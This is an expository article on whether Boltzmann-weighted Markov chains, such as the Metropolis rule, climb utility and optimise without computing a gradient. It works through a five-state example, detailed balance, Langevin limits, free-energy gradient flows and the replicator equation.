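# Can a system that moves between states with Boltzmann weights optimise without computing a gradient?

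## What does it mean to move between states with Boltzmann weights?

A Boltzmann chain is a random process that moves between states, favouring better states over worse ones by an exponential factor. Physicists use such processes to model matter at a fixed temperature, and statisticians use them to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. Economists use the same exponential formula to model how people choose. If the factor is strong enough, the process eventually spends most of its time in good states. It never computes a gradient, the direction in which the quality of states rises fastest, and its best-known version never compares more than two states at once. This makes it an awkward case for the theory of agency, which asks what it takes for a system to pursue a goal, because the chain tends to end up where an optimiser would without clearly pursuing that outcome.

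The state space is the set of all configurations the system can be in, such as all the arrangements of the molecules in a box or all the routes a commuter could take to work. Each state x has a utility U(x), a number that is higher for better states. "Better" has no moral or psychological meaning here. In physics, utility is minus the energy, so a ball at the bottom of a bowl has high utility. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (Hack, 2023) describes energy in thermodynamics and utility in the study of learning systems as playing the same role. Both fields predict a system's long-run behaviour by trading off one number attached to each state against uncertainty.

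The system is a Markov chain, which means that it moves in steps and the probabilities for its next state depend only on its current state. It also has a base distribution, which gives the probabilities of states, or of next states, before utility has any influence. For a particle moving at random on a line, the base distribution of the next move might be an equal chance of left or right.

For example, five states in a row, A to E, could have utilities 2, 1, 0, 1 and 3. E is the best state, A is a local peak because it is better than its only neighbour, and C is the valley between A and E. At each step, a walker on one of these states proposes to move left or right with equal probability, and it stays where it is if the move would take it off the end of the row.

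### The exponential weight

The Boltzmann weight, exp(βU(x)), multiplies the base probability of state x, where U(x) is the state's utility and the constant β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 every weight equals 1, so utility has no effect. As β grows, higher-utility states gain weight relative to lower-utility ones. At β = 1 the weights in the row are 7.39 for A, 2.72 for B, 1 for C, 2.72 for D and 20.09 for E, so E's weight is about 2.7 times A's and about 20 times C's.

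Only differences in utility affect how probable each state is, because adding 10 to every utility multiplies every weight by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution* (2020) treats this as the distinguishing property of Boltzmann distributions: at a given temperature, the ratio of two states' probabilities depends only on their difference in energy. An observer who knows the temperature and sees only how often each state occurs can therefore recover the energies up to an added constant.

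Toussaint (2024), in *Probabilities, Energy, Boltzmann, and Partition Function*, gives a short argument for why Boltzmann weights are exponential in energy. For two independent systems, the probability of a joint state is the product of the two separate probabilities, while its energy is the sum of the two energies. If probability is a fixed function of energy, that function must turn sums into products, and the exponential is the one that does. The argument assumes that energy alone determines probability, which, as Toussaint notes, holds in physics only at thermal equilibrium. It therefore explains the form of the weight but doesn't show that any particular system follows it.

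Ludwig Boltzmann derived the formula in 1868, when he extended James Clerk Maxwell's work on the energies of colliding gas molecules to gases under external forces. The biographical entry *Boltzmann, Ludwig* identifies his result as the Boltzmann factor. Josiah Willard Gibbs's 1902 book belongs to a later approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004) explains that this approach assigns probabilities to states of an entire system, whereas the earlier theory assigned them to states of single molecules. The change let the theory cover liquids and solids as well as gases. In 1953, five scientists at Los Alamos used the weight in a computer algorithm, which is named after Nicholas Metropolis, the first author of their paper. According to *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm* (Gubernatis, 2005), Rosenbluth recalled fifty years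 later that he and Arianna Rosenbluth had done all the work and that Metropolis had supplied computer time.

Psychology and economics arrived at Boltzmann weights by modelling choice. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose among options at random, and that the odds between any two options don't depend on what else is on offer. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats this as equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which is the Boltzmann formula with options in place of states. Daniel McFadden derived the logit model in 1974 from different assumptions, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). Each person picks the option with the highest utility, without error, but the analyst sees only part of that utility, and the unseen part varies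 from person to person. If the unseen parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the share of people who choose option i is exactly proportional to exp(σv(i)), where v is the visible part of utility. The constant σ corresponds to β and is larger when the unseen parts vary less. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) credits the Gumbel result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley and points out that the logit probability has the same form as that of a physical system with energy −v.

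Luce's model treats the chooser as inherently random, whereas in McFadden's derivation every chooser maximises perfectly. Both give the same choice probabilities, so exponential weights alone are not enough to identify the kind of process that produced them.

### Three rules that share the weight

"The system moves to its next state with probability proportional to exp(βU)" is an incomplete description because it doesn't specify which states are candidates. At least three different rules fit this description or one close to it.

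The global draw picks the next state from the whole state space. With base probability q(y) for each state y,

P(next state is y) = q(y) exp(βU(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of q(z) exp(βU(z)) over all states z.

The current state does not appear on the right-hand side, so each draw is independent of the last. To follow the rule exactly, a system needs the utility of every state to compute the sum Z, and this work grows with the number of states. However, its draws follow the Boltzmann distribution from the start. With equal base probabilities at β = 1, Z is proportional to the total of the five weights, 33.91, and the first draw lands on E with probability 20.09/33.91, or 0.59.

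The neighbour-weighted rule applies the same formula to the states next door:

P(x → y) = exp(βU(y)) / S(x), where S(x) is the sum of exp(βU(z)) over the neighbours z of x.

Each step depends only on the utilities of the neighbouring states. From D, a walker can step to C, with weight 1, or to E, with weight 20.09, so it steps to E with probability 0.95. An end state of the row counts as its own neighbour because a step off the edge leaves the walker where it was.

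Under the Metropolis rule, the walker at state x proposes one neighbour y at random, without regard to utility. If y is no worse than x, the walker moves there. If y is worse, the walker moves there with probability exp(β(U(y) − U(x))) and otherwise stays at x. The rule therefore needs only the difference in utility between the two states. At β = 1, the walker at D proposes E with probability 0.5 and always accepts, so it moves to E with probability 0.5. It moves to C with probability 0.5 × exp(−1), or 0.18, and stays at D with the remaining probability of 0.32.

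Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, stated the rule in terms of energy. A move that lowers the energy goes ahead, and one that raises it by ΔE goes ahead with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so that β is 1/kT. They wanted average properties of a substance made of several hundred interacting particles. Placing the particles at random and weighting each arrangement afterwards would have wasted nearly all the effort on arrangements of negligible weight, so they had the computer visit arrangements in proportion to their weights instead. Oddly, their first application had no use for the exponential. It concerned 224 rigid discs in a square, where a move either makes two discs overlap, at infinite cost, or changes the energy not at all. (When β rises as the run goes on, the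 same acceptance rule becomes simulated annealing, a method for finding a best state that MIT's *Simulated Annealing* (2015) describes.)

### Where each rule settles

A walker under any of these rules never stops permanently, but the probability of finding it in each state settles. The stationary distribution, written π, is the distribution that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged. If the walker can get from any state to any other, and the chain does not cycle through groups of states in a fixed order, then its probabilities approach π from every starting point. π(x) is also the long-run share of time that the walker spends in x.

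Finding π directly means solving one equation per state. Detailed balance often gives a shortcut. A chain satisfies it, as the University of British Columbia's *Lecture 3* (2022) defines the term, when

π(x) P(x → y) = π(y) P(y → x) for every pair of states x and y.

Once the chain has settled, each move happens exactly as often as its reverse. Any distribution that meets this condition, called detailed balance, is stationary, because the flows between each pair of states cancel and leave every state's total probability unchanged. The condition is easy to check, but a distribution can also be stationary without it, for instance when probability circulates round a loop.

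For the Metropolis rule, try π(x) proportional to exp(βU(x)), and let y be the better of two neighbouring states:

Uphill: exp(βU(x)) × ½ × 1 = ½ exp(βU(x)).

Downhill: exp(βU(y)) × ½ × exp(β(U(x) − U(y))) = ½ exp(βU(x)).

The two agree, so the Metropolis rule settles on the Boltzmann distribution, where E has the same probability of 0.59 that the global draw gives it at once. About 4% of all steps go from D to E, and about 4% go from E to D. The sum Z cancels because it divides both sides. Gubernatis calls detailed balance the key idea of the 1953 paper, although the paper never states it explicitly. The paper's proof uses a very large collection of copies of the system, all following the rule. Whenever one state holds more than its Boltzmann share relative to another, more copies move from the first to the second than move back, until the surplus is gone.

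Toussaint explains that a system can compute the energy of a state from that state alone, whereas Z depends on every state. A walker that has energies but not Z can therefore tell whether a step made things better or worse, but not whether a state is good in absolute terms or whether a far better region lies elsewhere. The walker on A has the same limitation with respect to E.

The long-run shares depend on two details of the set-up. First, proposals are symmetric: a walker on A proposes B as often as a walker on B proposes A. If a walker at either end always proposed moving inwards, this symmetry would fail and E's long-run share would drop from 0.59 to 0.50. Second, a refused move still counts as a step. Metropolis and colleagues were explicit about this, since leaving out refusals would undercount the states that walkers try and fail to leave. If we count only the steps on which the walker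 changes state, E gets 0.18 of the visits, no more than A and less than the 0.25 that B and D each get. E's lead over the other states therefore comes from the time the walker spends stuck there.

The neighbour-weighted rule has a different stationary distribution, proportional to exp(βU(x)) × S(x), where exp(βU(x)) is the state's own weight and S(x) is the sum of its neighbours' weights. Detailed balance confirms this, because multiplying by P(x → y) cancels S(x) and leaves exp(βU(x)) exp(βU(y)), which is the same in both directions. For E, the product is 20.09 × 22.80, or 458, out of a total of 618 for the row.

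| State | Utility | Global draw and Metropolis rule | Neighbour-weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| B | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| D | 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| E | 3 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Long-run probabilities at β = 1, with equal base probabilities for the global draw.

States B and D show the difference best. They have the same utility, and the Metropolis rule gives them the same share. Under the neighbour-weighted rule, a state's share also depends on its neighbours, so D gets more than twice as much as B because it lies next to E. The treatment of the end states matters even more here than before. If they did not count as their own neighbours, a walker on E would have to step back to D every time, and E would get 0.34 of the walker's time while D got 0.36, even though D has a third of E's utility.

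*Informed proposals for local MCMC in discrete spaces* (Zanella, 2017) treats the global draw and the neighbour-weighted rule as two ends of one family, in which the base distribution of the next state ranges from very wide to very narrow. With wide moves, the chain settles on the Boltzmann distribution. As the moves shrink, S(x) comes to resemble the weight of x itself, and the chain settles on the square of the Boltzmann distribution. Squaring exp(βU) gives exp(2βU), so a system that follows the neighbour-weighted rule in very small steps behaves in the long run as though its inverse temperature were twice the β in its formula. In the row, the rule puts 0.74 on E, which is between the 0.59 of a Boltzmann distribution at β = 1 and the 0.85 of one at β = 2.

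Zanella is interested in sampling, where settling on the wrong distribution is an error to correct. One remedy is to halve the exponent, which gives the right distribution in the limit of small steps. Another is to treat the neighbour-weighted choice as a proposal and add a Metropolis accept-or-reject step, which gives the right distribution exactly. A system that nobody designed as a sampler has no target distribution, so settling on a different one is not an error. But a claim that such a system "settles on the Boltzmann distribution" should state the rule by which it moves, because the claim holds for the global draw and for the Metropolis rule with symmetric proposals, but in general fails for the neighbour-weighted rule.

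At β = 1, all three rules leave the walker on E more than half the time, and none of them computes a slope. How to interpret this depends on three separate questions. The first is whether such a process climbs, meaning that utility tends to rise from wherever it starts, and if so, what drives the rise. The second is whether climbing counts as optimising under the definitions that theorists have proposed. The third is whether the process searches, meaning that it generates candidates, evaluates them and chooses among them before committing to one. Showing that a process climbs does not settle whether it optimises, and a process could optimise under those definitions without searching.

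## How can a rule that never computes a gradient climb one?

Under the Metropolis rule, a walker climbs because it rejects some downhill moves and accepts every uphill one. Its proposals have no preferred direction, so it would wander at random if it accepted them all. Rejecting only downhill moves makes the remaining steps point uphill on average. The rule uses only the difference in utility between two states, not a direction or a slope.

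### How large the drift is

Take a walker on a line, where the utility has slope g at the walker's position and right is uphill. At each step the walker proposes to move a short distance h to the left or the right with equal probability, so the proposals average zero and have variance σ² = h². A step to the right raises utility by about gh, and a step to the left lowers it by about as much. The two proposals contribute to the average step as follows:

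Right: ½ × h × 1 = ½h.

Left: ½ × (−h) × exp(−βgh) ≈ −½h(1 − βgh).

Average step: ½βgh² = (βσ²/2) × g.

When βgh is small, the average step, or drift, is approximately proportional to the slope, even though the walker never computes the slope. On steeper ground, downhill proposals lose more height, so the walker rejects more of them and drifts uphill faster.

The drift is small compared with the randomness. With β = 1, a slope of 1 and steps of 0.1, the walker rejects about one downhill proposal in ten, and its average step is only 0.005 uphill. Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random spread grows with its square root, so the drift takes about 400 steps to match the spread. Over a few dozen steps, the path looks random.

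The neighbour-weighted rule drifts twice as fast as the Metropolis rule. It steps right with probability of about ½(1 + βgh) and left with probability of about ½(1 − βgh), so its average step is βgh², or βσ² times the slope. Both rules make downhill steps rarer by the same amount, but the neighbour-weighted walker goes uphill when the Metropolis walker would stay put. The noise is the same under both rules, so doubling the drift has the same effect as doubling β. This explains Zanella's finding that small neighbour-weighted steps lead to the square of the Boltzmann distribution.

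In a space with many coordinates, the same argument applies to each coordinate separately, so the average step points along the gradient even though hardly any individual step does. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) derived this drift for neural networks in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They changed all of a network's parameters at random by small amounts, then applied the Metropolis rule to the change in the network's error, which corresponds to negative utility. They also showed that at infinite β, when the walker rejects every downhill move, the drift still points along the gradient. Its size is then about 0.4σ however steep the slope, because rejection no longer depends on how much worse a proposal is.

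They checked the result by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave, either by random changes or by gradient descent. At infinite β, the average of 1,000 independent random runs closely followed the gradient-descent path for a network with 90 parameters, with some discrepancy in the largest parameters. The average of 100 runs also matched gradient descent for a network with 7,489 parameters. At β = 1,000, individual runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average over 1,000 runs matched it approximately. The match also requires small steps. With larger steps, the process departs from gradient descent but can still learn, and with very large steps it learns too slowly to be useful.

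### The limit of very small steps

As the steps shrink and become more frequent, the Metropolis walker's jagged path turns into a continuous random motion called a Langevin diffusion. In one dimension, with time scaled so that the noise has unit variance, the motion follows

dX = (β/2) g(X) dt + dW,

where g(X) is the slope of utility at the current position and dW is random noise. This is gradient ascent with noise added. Choi (2019), in *Universality of the Langevin diffusion as scaling limit*, credits the first proof to Gelfand and Mitter. The theorem covers the whole random path, so it is stronger than a match between averages. It assumes a fixed number of dimensions and a utility whose gradient is bounded and changes smoothly enough.

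Choi proved that a second rule has the same limit. Under that rule, downhill moves happen at their ordinary rate, and uphill moves happen more often than they would on flat ground, by a factor of exp(β times the gain). The walker never rejects a move. Its drift comes from the extra uphill moves, but to first order the imbalance between uphill and downhill moves is the same as under the Metropolis rule. Rejection is therefore one way to produce the drift, and any other mechanism that creates the same imbalance would also work.

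Physicists use the correspondence in simulations. *Approximating the dynamical evolution of systems of strongly-interacting overdamped particles* (2010) points out that a single particle making small Metropolis moves drifts at a speed proportional to the force on it, as a real particle does in a thick fluid. The match is less reliable when many particles tend to move together, since the algorithm moves them one at a time. *The stochastic relativistic advection diffusion equation from the Metropolis algorithm* (2024) uses Metropolis steps instead of simulating the Langevin equation directly, because these steps preserve detailed balance for any time step size.

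The Metropolis rule settles on exactly the right distribution without using a gradient. *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures* (Wibisono, 2018) finds that the obvious alternative, computing the gradient at each step and adding noise, generally settles on the wrong distribution at any fixed step size. For example, if the target is a bell curve with variance 1, a step size of 0.1 gives a variance of about 1.05.

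The Metropolis rule also works where utility has no useful slope. If utility is 0 on the left half of an interval and 1 on the right half, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a method that follows the slope never moves. A Metropolis walker wanders until it crosses the jump, then rejects most moves back. At β = 1, it spends 73% of its time on the right half in the long run. The row of five states from A to E has no slope either, because there is nothing between neighbouring states, and the same rule works there unchanged. Where there is a slope, the drift follows it, but the rule only needs to compare the utilities of neighbouring states.

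### What rises over time

The walker's expected utility can fall from one step to the next. In the row, a Metropolis walker that starts on E has the highest possible utility, 3, so moving can only lower it. At β = 1 its expected utility falls towards 2.37, the average over the stationary distribution. Over the next step, expected utility rises by 0.32 if the walker is on B, 1.00 if it is on C and 0.82 if it is on D. It falls by 0.18 if the walker is on A and 0.14 if it is on E, the two peaks.

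On a smooth landscape, the expected change in utility over one small step is approximately

(βσ²/2) × g² + (σ²/2) × c,

where c is the curvature of utility, which is negative at the top of a hill. The first term comes from the drift and is never negative. The second comes from the noise. On a hilltop the slope is zero, so only the second term remains and expected utility falls. Whitelam and colleagues give a formula for the average error of their networks that contains only the first term. This is a good approximation when β is large and the slope is not close to zero, but it would wrongly predict that a population of walkers never loses utility.

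Free energy, which is expected utility plus 1/β times the entropy, never falls. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the states. It is zero when the walker is certain to be on one state, and its maximum for the five states in the row is 1.61, when all are equally likely. The table follows two Metropolis walkers at β = 1, one starting on the best state and one on the worst.

| Steps taken | Expected utility from E | Free energy from E | Expected utility from C | Free energy from C |
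|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.79 | 3.15 | 1.57 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 3.18 | 1.85 | 3.34 |
| Long run | 2.37 | 3.52 | 2.37 | 3.52 |

The sum of utility and entropy rises steadily in every case, even though either part can fall. The walker that starts on E loses utility but gains more than enough entropy to make up for it. For the walker that starts on C, entropy rises at first, then falls from 1.59 to 1.49 between the second and third steps as probability gathers on the peaks.

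The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a distribution p over the states and the Boltzmann distribution π, it is the sum over all states of p(x) ln(p(x)/π(x)). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Substituting exp(βU(x))/Z for π(x) gives

free energy of p = (ln Z − relative entropy of p to π) / β.

Since Z and β are constants, free energy rises exactly when p gets closer to π.

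We can see why p can't move away from π by imagining two large crowds of walkers, one distributed according to p and the other according to π. We see one walker's position and have to guess which crowd it came from. Relative entropy is the average strength of the evidence that position gives us when the walker comes from the first crowd. Every walker then takes one step. Seeing both the old and new positions would give us no more evidence than the old one did, because both crowds move by the same rule. The new position alone gives us at most that much evidence, and usually less. The second crowd is still distributed according to π, because π is stationary, so the first crowd must be at least as close to π as it was before.

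*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) formalises this argument and calls the result a generalised second law of thermodynamics. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) explains that the familiar second law, that entropy increases, is the special case in which the stationary distribution is uniform.

The argument works for any chain with a stationary distribution, but free energy as defined here rises only if that distribution is the Boltzmann distribution. The neighbour-weighted rule has a different stationary distribution. If a population of walkers in the row starts at the Boltzmann distribution and then follows the neighbour-weighted rule at β = 1, its free energy falls from 3.52 to 3.46. That rule instead raises a modified free energy, which adds a bonus to each state's utility for having good neighbours.

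Relative entropy is one of many measures of distance that shrink as the chain runs. *Entropy* (2010) proves this for a family of measures, one for each convex function of the ratio p(x)/π(x). The rise in free energy is therefore weak evidence that the chain optimises free energy in particular, since many other quantities improve just as reliably.

### The exact gradient

In 1998, Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto gave a stronger reason to single out free energy. They proved that, for Langevin diffusions, the distribution of walkers changes in the direction that raises free energy fastest. The result concerns the whole distribution and is exact, unlike the small-step approximation for a single Metropolis walker.

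"Fastest" depends on how we measure distance, because the steepest direction is the one with the greatest gain per unit of distance. On a hillside, we measure distance in metres. For distributions, Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto used the Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of earth. For any way of turning one pile into the other, we multiply each small amount moved by the square of the distance it travels, then add up the results. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest possible sum.

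Wibisono shows that the drift raises expected utility and the noise raises entropy, each by steepest ascent on its own part of the sum. In this description the noise is part of the climb, because entropy is one of the two terms being raised. Wibisono also notes that relative entropy has a single stationary point even when the target distribution has several peaks. The distribution of walkers therefore has no local peak to get stuck on, although a single walker in the row can linger on A, the lower of the two peaks.

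This theorem doesn't carry over directly to a system that jumps between separate states. Suppose there are two states one unit apart. Moving a small amount m of probability between them changes the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of √m. In a short time t, the chain moves an amount of probability roughly proportional to t, so it covers a distance roughly proportional to √t. Distance divided by time then grows without limit as t shrinks. Maas (2011), in *Gradient flows of the entropy for finite Markov chains*, concluded from this that the chain can't follow the gradient of any function under the Wasserstein distance, and constructed a different distance under which it does.

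The construction depends on detailed balance. Write r(x) for p(x)/π(x), which is above 1 when a state holds more than its long-run share. Detailed balance makes the net flow of probability from x to y equal to

π(x) P(x → y) × (r(x) − r(y)).

Probability therefore flows from overfull states to underfull ones. The slope of free energy between the same two states, however, depends on the difference of logarithms, ln r(x) − ln r(y). To make the flow match the slope, Maas let the cost of moving probability between two states depend on how full both already are, through a quantity called the logarithmic mean:

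(r(x) − r(y)) / (ln r(x) − ln r(y)).

Multiplying the slope by this mean gives the difference r(x) − r(y), so the flow and the gradient agree exactly. The theorem applies to chains that satisfy detailed balance and move at random moments in continuous time. In the same year, Alexander Mielke reached a related result for chemicals that react and diffuse, as *On microscopic origins of generalized gradient structures* (2015) describes. A finite chain corresponds to the case where each reaction turns one molecule of one chemical into one molecule of another.

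So a population of walkers can follow a gradient exactly, even though the system never computes one. The gradient depends on p, the share of the population in each state. A single walker has no access to p, because it occupies one state and compares one pair of utilities. The gradient exists in a mathematical description of many walkers, or of our uncertainty about one walker, and no part of the system represents it. These are good reasons not to describe the system as performing gradient ascent.

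The property is also very common. Dietert (2014), in *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains*, proved the converse of Maas's theorem: if a finite chain follows the gradient of relative entropy under some smooth distance, it must satisfy detailed balance. Following this gradient is therefore equivalent to detailed balance, which a process can satisfy without having a goal. With symmetric proposals, detailed balance holds even at β = 0, where utility has no influence. Probability then spreads evenly across the states, and the distribution climbs the gradient of entropy alone. Dietert also showed that with three or more states the distance is never unique, so the chain's behaviour doesn't determine the distance under which it is steepest ascent.

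The theorems still imply that a chain in which probability circulates round a loop can't be a gradient flow of relative entropy, even if it settles on the same distribution. They therefore describe the population's route to equilibrium, but not how any individual system produces it.

### The likeliest path

Gradients also appear in a study of whole paths, *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2024). The researchers wanted robots to explore more effectively during reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. They found that the most random distribution over continuous paths, given a limit on how much the robot's motion can vary at each point, is a diffusion. Adding a cost V for each position gives each path a Boltzmann weight that falls exponentially with the total cost along it.

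The supplement to *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* then derives an equation for the most likely path, assuming that paths are smooth. When the robot is equally manoeuvrable everywhere, the acceleration along this path is −C∇V, where ∇V is the gradient of the cost and C describes how freely the robot can move in each direction. The supplement compares this to inertial gradient descent, in which a point picks up speed as it moves downhill, but the equation has no friction term to bring the point to rest.

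The sign in this equation is doubtful. The most likely path is the one with the largest weight, and maximising the weight directly gives an acceleration of +C∇V. The qualitative conclusion still holds after this correction if the path's end point is free. For a cost of ½x² with C = 1, the most likely path over a long period is close to x₀exp(−t), which is the path ordinary gradient descent takes from the starting position x₀. The robot slows down as it nears the minimum. Under the supplement's equation, a robot starting from rest would swing back and forth through the minimum forever.

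The finding supports the idea that exponential weights can produce gradient-like motion, but it concerns a different kind of system. A Boltzmann chain weights only the next state, whereas these weights apply to whole paths, so penalties later in a path affect the next step. Berrueta and colleagues also say that robots don't move this way spontaneously. A learning algorithm has to find a way of acting that produces the right distribution of paths, which itself takes a good deal of optimising.

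### After the chain settles

Once a Metropolis walker has settled, detailed balance makes upward and downward moves equally frequent, so on average the walker no longer climbs. In the row at β = 1, about 11% of steps go up, 11% go down, and 78% leave the walker where it is. The same rule still favours the better of two states, but the walker spends most of its time on the peaks, where no nearby state is better, and this exactly offsets the preference.

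A recording of the settled chain would therefore look statistically the same played forwards or backwards. Whenever the walker is on C, the worst state, its utility one step later is 1, because both neighbours of C have utility 1 and the walker always accepts an uphill move. Its utility one step earlier was also 1, because it can only reach C from those neighbours. Every climb out of C is matched by a descent into it, so someone who watched only the climbs would wrongly conclude that the walker was making progress.

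The climb shows up in two other ways. First, we can start the walker in an unusual state and watch it approach equilibrium. From C, the chance of an upward move is 100% on the first step, 50% on the second and 34% on the third, while the chance of a downward move is 0%, 18% and 12%. The gap closes as the walker settles, and whether such a temporary climb counts as optimising depends on the definition. Second, we can compare the settled walker with a baseline. At β = 0, it would spend equal time on all five states and its average utility would be 1.4, whereas at β = 1 the average is 2.37. That difference lasts as long as the chain runs, even though the settled walker moves down as often as up.

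## What does the inverse temperature change about where the system settles?

Raising the inverse temperature β moves the settled distribution away from the base distribution and towards the states with the highest utility U(x). The settled probability π(x) of a state is its base probability q(x) times its Boltzmann weight exp(βU(x)), divided by the sum Z of these products over all states. At high β, a Metropolis walker may take a very long time to reach this distribution.

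### The limits of β

At β = 0 the settled distribution is the base distribution, which in the row of five states gives an average utility of 1.4.

As β grows without limit, all the probability goes to the best states. E's advantage over A, the second-best state, grows from a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 10. States that tie for best keep the ratios they had in the base distribution (*On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, 2014), because their weights are equal at every β. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, describes this limit as conditioning, which means it gives the distribution we would get if we started from q and learned for certain that the state is one of the best. We can undo any finite β by applying −β afterwards, but the limit is irreversible because no weight can restore a probability that has reached zero. For the same reason,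 a state that the base distribution excludes stays excluded at every β.

A negative β favours the worst states. At β = −1 the walker spends 52% of its time on C and 3% on E, and its average utility is 0.60. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) calls the limit of β towards minus infinity perfectly "anti-rational". A system near this limit is as selective as one with a large positive β, because reversing the sign of β has the same effect as reversing the sign of every utility.

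The neighbour-weighted rule does not always have the same high-β limit. If the end states of the row don't count as their own neighbours, an infinite β puts half the probability on D and half on E, so the average utility is 2 instead of 3. The results below are about the Boltzmann distribution, so they apply to the global draw and, with a uniform q, to the Metropolis rule.

### How much utility an increase in β adds

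To see how each probability responds to β, take the logarithm of π(x):

ln π(x) = ln q(x) + βU(x) − ln Z.

When β increases slightly, the second term grows at the rate U(x). The third changes at the rate m, the expected utility, because differentiating Z multiplies each of its terms by that state's utility. So ln π(x) grows at the rate U(x) − m, and

rate of change of π(x) = π(x) × (U(x) − m).

As β rises, a state gains probability as long as its utility is above the current average. In the row, A has a utility of 2, so at first it gains along with E. A's probability peaks at 0.24 when β is about 0.57, where the average reaches 2, then falls to 0.22 at β = 1 and 0.12 at β = 2.

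Multiplying each of these rates by U(x) and adding them up gives the rate of change of expected utility:

sum of π(x) × U(x) × (U(x) − m) = sum of π(x) × (U(x) − m)².

The two sums are equal because the deviations from the average, weighted by π(x), sum to zero. The right-hand side is the variance of utility. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, obtains the same result from ln Z, whose first derivative gives the mean and second gives the variance. Since a variance is never negative, raising β never lowers expected utility, and raises it unless all states with positive probability have the same utility.

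| β | Probability of E | Expected utility | Variance of utility | Relative entropy from uniform (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.37 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.82 | 0.23 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 2.32 |

The first unit of β adds 0.97 to expected utility, the second 0.44 and the third 0.13. Returns must diminish eventually in any finite state space, because expected utility can't exceed the utility of the best state. But they need not diminish from the start. If good states are very rare, nearly all the probability is on poor states at low β, so the variance in utility is tiny and the first units of β add almost nothing.

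### Raising β as gradient ascent

Biologists know the equation for the change in π(x) as the replicator equation. It describes a population whose types have different fitnesses, or growth rates. A type's share grows in proportion to its current share times the amount by which its fitness exceeds the average. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* gives the solution, in which each type's starting share is multiplied by the exponential of the product of its fitness and the elapsed time, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to one. So if a population starts with shares q(x) and its types grow at rates U(x), its shares after time β are the Boltzmann distribution π(x).

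The variance identity also has a biological counterpart, Fisher's fundamental theorem, which relates the rise in average fitness to the variance of fitness. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats the theorem as a mathematical fact that happens to model evolution. The shared equation is therefore not evidence that anything in a Boltzmann chain reproduces or undergoes selection.

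Richardson proves that the replicator equation is gradient ascent on expected utility. As with the gradients of free energy described earlier, this result depends on how we measure distance between distributions. It uses the Fisher metric, in which the squared length of a small change v to the distribution π is the sum of v(x)²/π(x) over all states. Under this metric, raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 is a much larger step than raising one from 0.50 to 0.51.

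The steepest change gains the most expected utility for its length. Its v(x) must be proportional to π(x) × (U(x) − λ) for some constant λ, or another change of the same length could gain more. The changes must add up to zero to keep the total probability at one, so λ equals the average utility m. This gives the replicator equation.

Richardson justifies using the Fisher metric by citing Nikolai Chentsov's theorem that, up to a constant factor, it is the only metric that stays the same when we redescribe the outcomes without losing information. Other metrics give other paths. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers ordinary gradient ascent on the exponents, with one exponent for each option. This also ends up on the best options, but it does not preserve the probability ratios between options that tie for best, and the one that starts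 out more probable pulls further ahead.

This gradient differs from the ones that the population of walkers follows as it settles at a fixed β, when its distribution changes over time in the direction that raises free energy. Each point on the path here is a distribution that has already settled at some β, and expected utility rises along the path. Once a chain with a fixed β has settled, it stays at one point on the path. It moves along the path only if something outside the chain changes β, so the theorem does not show that the chain itself performs gradient ascent.

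Richardson studies learning, where β measures how much a learner trusts a piece of information. Applying the same information twice, with β₁ and then β₂, is equivalent to applying it once with β₁ + β₂, so each increase in β continues from the result of the previous one.

### A price on information

The Boltzmann distribution is also the solution to a trade-off. Suppose that a system gains from high expected utility but pays for moving away from its base distribution, and that the cost is the relative entropy of its distribution p from q, divided by β. Its net gain is

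J(p) = sum of p(x)U(x) − (1/β) × sum of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

Adding a little probability to state x changes J at the rate

U(x) − (1/β) × (ln(p(x)/q(x)) + 1).

At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every state. Otherwise, moving some probability from a state with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase J. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for p(x) gives p(x) = q(x) exp(βU(x))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) shows that this maximum is unique, because J curves downwards in every direction. With a uniform base, J differs from free energy only by a constant, so this is the maximum the chain approaches over time.

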